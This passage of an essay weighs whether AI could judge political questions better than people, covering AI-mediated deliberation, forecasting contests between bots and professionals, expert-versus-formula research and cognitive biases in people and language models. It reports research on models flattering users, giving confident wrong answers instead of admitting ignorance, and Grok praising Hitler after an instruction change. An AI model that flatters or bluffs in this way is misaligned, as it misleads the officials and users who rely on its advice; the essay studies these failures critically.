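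Giving models different evidence may help more than using models from different companies. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identified members of the public in recordings of council meetings. All three used the same underlying model but received different information. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, better than any of them alone. This fits Hayek's point that useful knowledge is local. Officials could also write down their own estimates before seeing a model's answer, which would at least preserve whatever independence they have.

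### Using AI to help people deliberate

Other researchers use AI to help groups of people decide for themselves. Public deliberation can work well but take a long time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how American patients, doctors and other experts spent 20 years working out a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a faster method, the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes and shows the group the top drafts. The members then rank these, criticise the winner and vote again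 on revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes.

The experiments, which DeepMind reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved 5,734 people, who rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements. DeepMind also reported that groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

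A statement that everyone can accept may still be wrong, and it may be acceptable because it is vague. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never treated consensus as the goal of deliberation. Discussion gives people information they lacked, but it also makes their judgements less independent, which creates some tension with the jury theorem.

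Later experiments tested AI systems that join live discussions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, which had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member knew different facts, much like the people in Hayek's economy, so the group had to combine them to find the best choice. Some groups had an AI facilitator, while others had a human one, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. The AI increased the amount of information people shared, mainly by drawing out the least active members.

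DeepMind researchers got less encouraging results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide a real donation budget between charities after talking for five minutes. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although most groups agreed so closely without them that there was little room to improve. People still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the most talkative members dominated about as much as they did without one.

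The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups with one type of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points lower than groups without AI did. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The researchers suspect that facilitators gave unusual suggestions more weight by restating them. A human chair can do the same, but different chairs would probably push in different directions. If every citizens' assembly in the world used the same AI facilitator, it could push them all the same way, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

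Some people will not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it. Others may not have the time, since even with a fast mediator people have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but if a million representatives ran on one model, they might share its mistakes.

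In *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*, Chowdhury wants international bodies to use AI to summarise arguments and show where people disagree, while people still make the decisions. He points to citizen forums on AI governance in Taiwan that used AI-assisted moderation. These forums show that the method can work for hundreds of people in one country. A worldwide version would also have to persuade governments to act on what their citizens concluded.

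### What many decision-makers do badly

Systems with many decision-makers are often slow when everyone has to act at once. Better deliberation in each country would not remove the incentive to build a weapon before a rival does, and it may not stop countries from competing for supplies in an emergency. By April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other goods. Each government could defend its decision to its own citizens, but together the restrictions made it harder to send supplies where they would save the most lives.

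Connections between the centres can also spread a failure faster than anyone can understand it. Heylighen lists such cascades among the main dangers on the way to a global brain. In August 2003 several power lines failed in Ohio. A software fault had disabled the local company's alarms, and the operators of neighbouring networks could see only part of the problem. The failures spread within minutes and cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A single operator with a complete view might have stopped this, though a fault in that operator's software could have put an even larger area at risk. Congress left many companies running the network but made common reliability rules compulsory.

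Separate institutions can act quickly if they already trust one another and want the same result. During the financial crisis, six central banks cut their interest rates on the same day, 8 October 2008. They had similar aims, and their officials were used to working together. A response to a new pandemic might need nearly two hundred governments to act almost as quickly, including some that would gain by waiting for the others to go first.

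## Does AI predict and judge better than people in political matters?

Supporters of a central AI mostly assume that it would be more accurate about politics than people are. Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before language models existed, and the formulas usually did at least as well.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the same information about a person. To predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, a psychologist can read his file, interview him and form an opinion, or a clerk can put a few facts, such as his age and number of convictions, into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, and the formula almost always did as well or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl wrote that later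 studies had "tended overwhelmingly" to agree.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing predictions by formulas and experts, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63 studies and experts in 8, while the other 65 showed no real difference. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe formulas as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" human judgement. That is accurate, but in nearly half of the studies the two performed about equally well.

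Other reviews found a smaller advantage or none. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health predictions and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinicians. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas rarely diagnosed illness better than doctors did. Usually, the method that missed fewer sick patients also gave more false alarms.

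Because it is consistent, a crude formula can beat someone who knows much more. Suppose a formula that predicts election winners from the state of the economy alone is right 60 per cent of the time. An expert who follows the formula in three elections out of four, and overrules it in the fourth for reasons that turn out to be worthless, will be right 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 per cent of the time.

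### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts do any better in politics. From the 1980s he asked 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic affairs to estimate the chances of future events. A typical question offered three possibilities, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts often did no better than someone who gave all three the same chance. More expertise made them more confident but not more accurate, and Tetlock found no subject on which they clearly beat even crude rules, such as assuming a trend would continue.

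People who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, whom Tetlock called "foxes", outperformed the "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea.

Later tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies showed that people can learn to forecast politics over shorter periods. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved volunteers' accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. The best volunteers became known as superforecasters. According to research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

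### When to trust an expert's intuition

*Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) explains Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a regular setting and long practice. The setting must contain valid cues, meaning noticeable signs with a stable connection to what happens next. Practice helps only if feedback is quick and clear. For example, a nurse on a newborn ward may sense that a baby has an infection, and she soon finds out whether she was right. Confidence is not evidence of skill, because people also feel confident when they are guessing.

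Someone can meet the conditions for one part of a job and not for another. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. A diplomat may have learned to tell when the other side is bluffing but have no special ability to predict whether its government will last ten years.

Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A government AI could make the same mistake if it forecast riots in a district, the police moved in, and their presence provoked the riots.

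### Is politics predictable enough for a machine?

McEvoy relies on these conditions and points out that algorithms do better than people where the cues are weak. She concludes that AI makes "reliably accurate" judgements in settings like governance.

This conclusion goes too far, because a method can do better than people and still be unreliable. The formula in the election example beat the expert but was still wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the economy indicated the winner only half of the time, the formula and the expert would both be right 50 per cent of the time, and a more powerful computer would not help. Kahneman and Klein thought that long-term political forecasts came close to this. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

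A formula also needs an outcome that people can measure, many similar past cases, and a world that doesn't change too much. Bank loans meet all three conditions, since millions of people have borrowed money and either repaid it or not. A decision on whether to recognise a breakaway state meets none of them well. Language models are more flexible than Meehl's formulas because they can read and reason about an unfamiliar case, but they still need present evidence that helps predict the outcome.

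Politics includes both kinds of setting. Anyone who knows the party leaders' instructions can usually predict next week's vote in parliament, but nobody has shown that they can predict whether a peace agreement will last for 20 years. Whether AI is better at political forecasting therefore depends on the question and how far ahead the forecast is.

### AI against professional forecasters

A forecaster's success rate means little by itself, because some questions, such as whether the sun will rise, are easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that forecasters can be ranked only by comparing them on the same questions. The forecasting site Metaculus does this with a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Most of the bots are language models that developers have equipped with news search tools.

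Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how the comparison worked in early 2026. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, which came in three forms:

- **Yes or no:** Will the American government list the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May? (It did.)
- **A number:** What will the average price of petrol in the United States be in April? (It was $4.10 a gallon.)
- **Multiple choice:** Where will March 2026 rank among the warmest Marches on record? (It was second or third.)

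The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot could not get onto the team through luck on these 99. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score compares how much probability each team gave the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it probability *b* and the professionals *p*, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b* ÷ *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots gave it 50 per cent and the professionals 60, the bots would score −18. Confident mistakes lower the score heavily. If the bots gave it 1 per cent and the professionals 10, the bots would score −230.

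| Season | Bots' average score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would trail by roughly 20 points if they gave a 49 per cent chance to everything that the professionals correctly rated at 60 per cent, and by 0.26 points if they gave it 59.8 per cent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculated that if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap about 94 per cent of the time.

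The spring results were consistent with anything from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots, so they do not prove that the two groups are equally good. The professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots seemed better at predicting numbers and worse at the other two kinds of question, though there were too few questions to be sure. In the summer, professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so the quality of the bots mattered more than their number.

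AI forecasting has improved quickly. When Metaculus (2026) announced its new benchmark in February 2026, it said that humans still led but that AI models might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Within months, the best bots had almost caught up.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. Hundreds of people and bots had forecast questions such as the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Those whose forecasts were closest for longest scored the most points. AIs came first, second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a simple bot run by Metaculus came 37th out of 551 in the summer of 2025. The Cup is a weaker test than the contest against professionals,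 because its entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Its scoring may also favour bots, which can update their forecasts at any hour.

### Copying the market

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as records of armed conflict, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters. One of these systems, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions.

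Some of the AI's success may come from the markets. Forecasters on ForecastBench could see the current market price, which is itself a forecast. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown, and that none clearly beat it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the claim of parity between AI and human forecasters. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and turned out to be right. One example doesn't establish a pattern, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The company also cites Metaculus's statement that the professionals had led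 by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but not in the two 2026 contests. The point about copying market prices still matters for governments, because a finance minister can look up a price without an AI and would need the AI most for questions that no market covers.

Few of these contests include people who study politics for a living. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares the forecasts of experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, but its expert forecasts cover only six main events, too few to rank the forecasters.

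Even so, the best AI systems now forecast events a few months away about as well as the best human forecasters. These systems are probably better than most ministers and their advisers, since superforecasters are much more accurate than ordinary forecasters. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. This makes it easier to argue that governments have a duty to consult AI, because McEvoy's duty applies only when the effort is reasonable.

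There is much less evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage there, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

### What a policy would cause

A government needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Cities with more crime often hire more police, so an AI could correctly predict high crime from the size of a city's police force. A mayor who took this to mean that police cause crime might dismiss half the officers and make crime worse.

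Asking the AI to forecast the result of each option does not fully solve this. Suppose it predicts that unemployment will be low if the central bank raises interest rates and high if it doesn't. This could be an excellent forecast because central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong, but it doesn't mean that raising rates creates jobs. The bank will also choose only one option, so nobody will find out what the other would have done.

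Researchers can check causal predictions against experiments. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. In a typical experiment, some people read a political message and others did not, and researchers compared their opinions. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the model did at least as well as human forecasters. It was about as accurate on experiments not yet published, so its accuracy did not come only from results in its training data.

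This is good evidence that AI can predict some causes and effects, and models have improved greatly since. But reading a message changes an opinion within minutes, and most participants in the experiments do not affect one another. A new tariff changes what companies buy, how other countries retaliate and who wins the next election, and each of those changes affects the others.

Tests of AI policy advice often measure agreement with experts rather than results. In *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025), Pierre Le Coz and colleagues compared language models' choices of homelessness policies with those of local experts in several cities. Such a comparison can reveal advice that experts would find strange, but it can't show which policy would house more people when a model and an expert disagree. Agreement doesn't show that a model is accurate either, since a model that always agreed with the experts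 Tetlock studied would have made the same mistakes they did.

McEvoy suggests judging an AI's past decisions by simulating what would have happened otherwise. The simulation would depend on the same kind of assumptions as the original advice, so it could contain the same error. She adds that if it is hard to tell whether the AI chose the best option, it is also hard to show that it did meaningful damage. But damage can be enormous and still hard to detect. Countries burned leaded petrol for decades before researchers established how badly it harmed children's brains.

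Even perfect predictions of each policy's effects would not be enough to choose between policies. For example, people could agree on what a carbon price would do and still disagree about who should pay it. A forecasting contest can't resolve that kind of disagreement, because no later event would prove one side right.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Many forecasters think it is best to combine human and machine judgement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) takes this view, but as an opinion rather than a test result. Riviere treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster whose opinion he can compare with his own.

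People do better with AI than without it. In an experiment with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that help from a language model made their forecasts about a quarter more accurate. But even with this help, they may still have been less accurate than the best AI working alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. People often could not tell when to overrule the AI. These experiments mostly covered narrower tasks than politics and used older AI systems, but the results cast doubt on the expectation that human review improves every decision, and they support the claim that leaders might waste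 an AI's good advice.

Politics is different because officials often know things that the AI doesn't, such as what a foreign minister said in private, and because they may stop checking the AI's output, as the Polish officials may have done. Kahneman and Klein warned that people become more passive when algorithms are in charge. If officials approve the AI's decisions without using what they know, their approval doesn't make those decisions more accurate.

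Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks AI's great advantage is the amount of research it can do. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He suspects that working out how to use forecasts in decisions may now be harder than producing accurate ones.

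### What test would settle it?

The fairest test would use policies that governments introduce in some places before others. In the late 1990s, for example, Mexico began paying poor families to send their children to school, starting in randomly chosen villages. Researchers could then measure the effects of the payments by comparing these villages with the ones that had to wait.

Before the results of such a trial were known, three groups would predict the effects of each option after one year and after five. The first would be officials and specialists, the second officials working with an AI, and the third the AI alone. None would see a market price or the others' answers. The trials would need to come from many countries, because a system that did well in the United States but badly in Nigeria would be a poor candidate for world authority. If the AI alone predicted the five-year effects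 more accurately than the specialists in every region, it would be hard to deny that it judged this kind of policy better.

Such a test would have to be large. In the spring 2026 contest, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions. Governments also cannot randomly assign wars or nuclear treaties, so the test would leave out some of the most important decisions.

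Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to test, and preventing such catastrophes is one of the main reasons for wanting a central AI. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear war at 1 per cent every year, and another puts it at 5 per cent. Under Metaculus's formula, the first scores about 4 points more than the second for each year without a war, whichever is right. If the true chance were 5 per cent a year, there would still be about a one in five chance of 30 years without a war, and the forecaster who underestimated the danger would then have the better record.

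## Are AI systems less biased than people?

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from contrasting human rulers, who are tired, partisan and easily swayed, with a machine that is none of these. McEvoy, for example, points out that AI systems do not suffer from low blood sugar or let personal beliefs distort their judgement. Bias here means error in the same direction across many judgements. Some of the most famous evidence of human bias is weak, though less striking findings have held up well.

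### The hungry judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after a meal break. The researchers speculated that making repeated decisions had tired the judges, so they took the easier option of refusing.

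*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) shows that writers on AI and law often use this study to answer worries about biased algorithms. They reason that if hunger leads judges to keep people in prison, even a flawed machine looks like an improvement.

But the order of the cases was probably not random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took lawyers into account, but they did not report whether it shrank.

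Glöckner (2016) found another explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* by simulating a judge who never gets tired. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who wants to finish before lunch will avoid starting a case that looks long. With five minutes left, only 12 per cent of the favourable cases in the simulation would fit, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable cases would therefore fall from 36 per cent of the total to about 13 per cent of those that fit, and the judge would seem much harsher before lunch without deciding any case differently.

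Glöckner's simulation reproduced only part of the pattern. The simulated judge approved about 45 per cent of requests at the start of a session instead of 65 per cent, and time management could explain a fall of only 15 to 45 percentage points. Chatziathanasiou concludes that there is no hungry judge effect, but this goes further than the evidence, since hunger or tiredness may explain some of the rest. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of this study, it might still have accepted new risks to fix a problem that came mostly from the timetable.

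### Does making decisions wear people out?

Danziger and colleagues suggested an explanation based on ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses a limited supply of mental energy. In a typical experiment, some people do a task that requires self-control, others do an easier one, and then everyone takes the same test.

Psychologists measure the difference between two groups with a number called *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the usual spread within a group. Glöckner calculates that the fall in the parole study is equivalent to a *d* of 1.96, about the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. If tiredness had an effect that large, people would notice it without a study.

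Large replications have found little or no ego-depletion effect. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people and found a *d* of 0.04. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), by Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a *d* of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. At that size, a rested person picked at random would outperform a tired one about 52 per cent of the time. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), with 12 laboratories, found a significant effect, but its *d* was only 0.10.

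The theory still has defenders. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* argues that tired people are saving the energy they have left, and can do as well as before if they are paid enough. If so, tiredness should matter least when people care most about the result. These experiments also tested short periods of effort, whereas a minister who has negotiated all night has gone without sleep, which clearly does impair thinking.

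### The biases that hold up

Other human biases are easy to reproduce. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a set of well-known experiments with 6,344 volunteers in 36 groups. The strongest effects included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. People who first saw a number far too high for the population of Chicago gave higher estimates than those who saw one far too low. Across four such questions, the effect size *d* ranged from 1.17 to 2.42.

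Wording also affected people's answers. In one experiment, people chose between two plans for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. They were more likely to choose the plan certain to save 200 when the researchers described the results as lives saved rather than as deaths, although each plan was the same under both descriptions. This effect, called framing, had a *d* of 0.60. People were also much less willing to "forbid" speeches against democracy than to refuse to "allow" them.

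The sunk-cost effect was smaller, with a *d* of 0.27. People were keener to go to a football match on a freezing day if they had paid for their ticket than if it had been free. Two more surprising findings about politics did not replicate. For example, seeing an American flag did not make Americans more conservative.

Politicians appear no less biased than the people who elect them. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports similar tests on sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. More than 370 took the tests on sunk costs and the status quo, and 155 took the one on framing. Framing affected the politicians strongly. They were more likely than ordinary citizens to stay with a failing programme that had already cost money, and to prefer whichever policy the researchers called the current one. The researchers add, in Good Authority's *This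 fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, that larger past losses did not put the politicians off.

There is also good evidence that voters think short-term. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded a president's party for relief spending after disasters but not for spending to prevent them, and estimated that each dollar spent on prevention saved about 15 dollars in later damage. So supporters of AI are right that human politics is biased, even though the hungry judges are a poor example.

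### Do language models have the same biases?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they probably have some of people's biases. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on 220 decision scenarios and collected 2.8 million answers. Across eight biases, including anchoring and framing, the models answered as the bias predicts in 18 to 57 per cent of instances.

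More recent models are biased in a less human way. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models released in 2025, including versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each of the 30 management scenarios had two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a stray number. Kraishan ran the scenarios 12,350 times in total and measured how far the detail moved the answers along a scale.

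The models' answers moved towards an anchor, as people's do, by about 16 per cent of the scale. But when Kraishan changed the framing, the answers moved 34 per cent of the scale in the opposite direction from people's. A model that overreacts in this direction is still influenced by the wording, and an auditor who looked only for human errors would miss it. The study had no human participants and only five scenarios for each bias, so it cannot show whether the models were more or less biased than people overall.

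Some direct comparisons favour AI. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5's judgements violated the researchers' standard 18.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for people. It also cites one set of tests in which models preferred change and another in which they preferred the status quo.

Models showed more omission bias than people, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing whatever the consequences. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit a deer and whose friend can end its suffering. In one version the friend waits for permission, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A driver who wants the deer put down should answer yes when asked whether to give permission in the first version, and no when asked whether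 to stop the friend in the second. Answering no both times means choosing whichever option requires no action.

Eight models, mostly small or older ones, showed omission bias in 6 to 55 per cent of 218 scenarios. Lee and colleagues had selected these scenarios as likely to provoke the bias, and the models' average rate was 30 per cent on them, compared with 17 per cent on a random sample. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias, but it often chose to intervene in both versions of a scenario, so 29 per cent of its pairs of answers were still inconsistent.

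In this test, doing nothing always meant answering "no", so a model that tended to say no would also look biased towards inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), found that the models tested had a stronger bias towards inaction (omission bias) than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", which people did not, so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question.

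A government might ask an AI either whether to send peacekeepers to a country or whether to keep them at home. If the AI would answer no to both questions, the official who chose the wording has unknowingly made the decision.

### Political slant and flattery

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. The study measured how the answers sounded to Americans, and an answer can sound partisan because the facts favour one side. But even if its answers were correct, a system that half the public sees as an opponent would struggle to govern.

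Developers have tried to correct political bias in their models. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested several models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, such as requests for essays defending a Democratic policy and a Republican one. Responses from its Claude Sonnet 4.5 were even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. These results call for some caution because an Anthropic model graded the responses, although it ranked a competitor's model first.

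Balance between America's two parties is also a narrow test for a world authority. A health policy that seems moderate in Ohio might seem extreme in Sweden. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) had models describe thousands of political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. A model could judge the same person differently in English and Chinese. If a central AI did this, two countries in a dispute could ask it who was right, each in its own language, and receive different answers.

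Models also tend to agree with whoever is using them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models on people's accounts of their own behaviour and found that the models approved of the users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human judges did. In a separate experiment, people who received flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, but rated those replies as better. Human advisers flatter leaders too, though a leader with several advisers has some chance of finding one who objects. McEvoy wants politicians to use AI to re-examine their opinions, but a flattering AI would make them more confident in those opinions.

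### Guessing

An adviser should also admit when it does not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models fail to do this on difficult factual questions. Its measure is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than admitting ignorance, on 59 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* put this share at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 per cent would give about 18 wrong answers and admit ignorance 12 times, while the one with a rate of 4 per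 cent would give about one wrong answer.

These guesses may be wrong in all directions, so the figures do not strictly measure bias. The figures still matter because an official cannot easily tell a guess from knowledge. The low rates for some models suggest that developers can greatly reduce this problem.

### Where the biases come from and what reduces them

Some biases come from the training data. If most of the text about a country was written by foreign journalists, the model will learn mostly about what interested them, which may be wars and scandals more than schools and harvests.

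Other biases come from the training that turns a model into a helpful chatbot, in which people often rate its answers. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without this training and concluded that the training was the likely source of both the omission bias and the tendency to say no. *CogBias* (2026) reports earlier findings that training models to follow instructions sometimes makes them more sensitive to framing.

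Ratings can also reward flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

Developers' deliberate choices can also bias an AI system. In July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok, encouraging it to be less politically correct. Grok soon praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised and removed the instructions. A few lines of text had changed the behaviour of a system with millions of users, whereas no single adviser to a government could change the behaviour of its whole civil service.

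Several remedies help, but none works everywhere:

- **Larger models:** The larger version of Llama 3.1 showed omission bias in 11 per cent of scenarios, compared with 49 per cent for the smaller one. Lee and colleagues found smaller improvements in two other families of models.
- **Longer reasoning:** Kraishan found no reliable reduction in bias when models reasoned for longer before answering.
- **Restating the numbers:** Telling models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five of Kraishan's scenarios, but only by about a tenth, which could have been chance.
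- **Stating a principle:** Asking models to state a moral principle before deciding reduced omission bias on average. Asking them to answer and then argue against their answer increased it.
- **Asking for neutrality:** Westwood and colleagues found that people saw less slant when the researchers had told the model to be neutral.

### Bias and noise

Even if an AI is more biased than a person, it may still make smaller errors overall, because people's judgements also contain noise. Suppose officials have to estimate how many thousand homes a flood will damage. Their bias is their average error, and their noise is the standard deviation of their errors, a measure of how widely they scatter around that average. The two combine in a simple formula:

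mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A hypothetical official who overestimates by 2 on average, with noise of 6, has a mean squared error of 2² + 6² = 40. An AI with twice the bias, 4, but noise of only 1 has an error of 4² + 1² = 17, less than half as much, so replacing the official with the AI would be a clear improvement.

But if the AI replaced a group of nine independent people who average their estimates, the error would roughly double. Averaging reduces the group's noise from 6 to 6 ÷ √9 = 2, because the random errors partly cancel out. The group's bias stays at 2, so its error is 2² + 2² = 8. Even averaging the estimates of three independent people would give an error of 16, slightly lower than the AI's. Asking the AI nine times would hardly help, because most of its error is bias.

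| Who makes the estimate | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| One AI | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Nine independent people | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine people whose random errors have a correlation of 0.3 | 2 | 3.7 | 17.6 |
| Nine independent people with a larger shared bias | 4 | 2 | 20 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the group's advantage over the AI depends on its members making different errors. Ministers who read the same briefing tend to make similar ones, and if their random errors have a correlation of 0.3, the advantage disappears. The AI would also do better if everyone in the group shared a strong bias, such as a belief that their own side would easily win a war.

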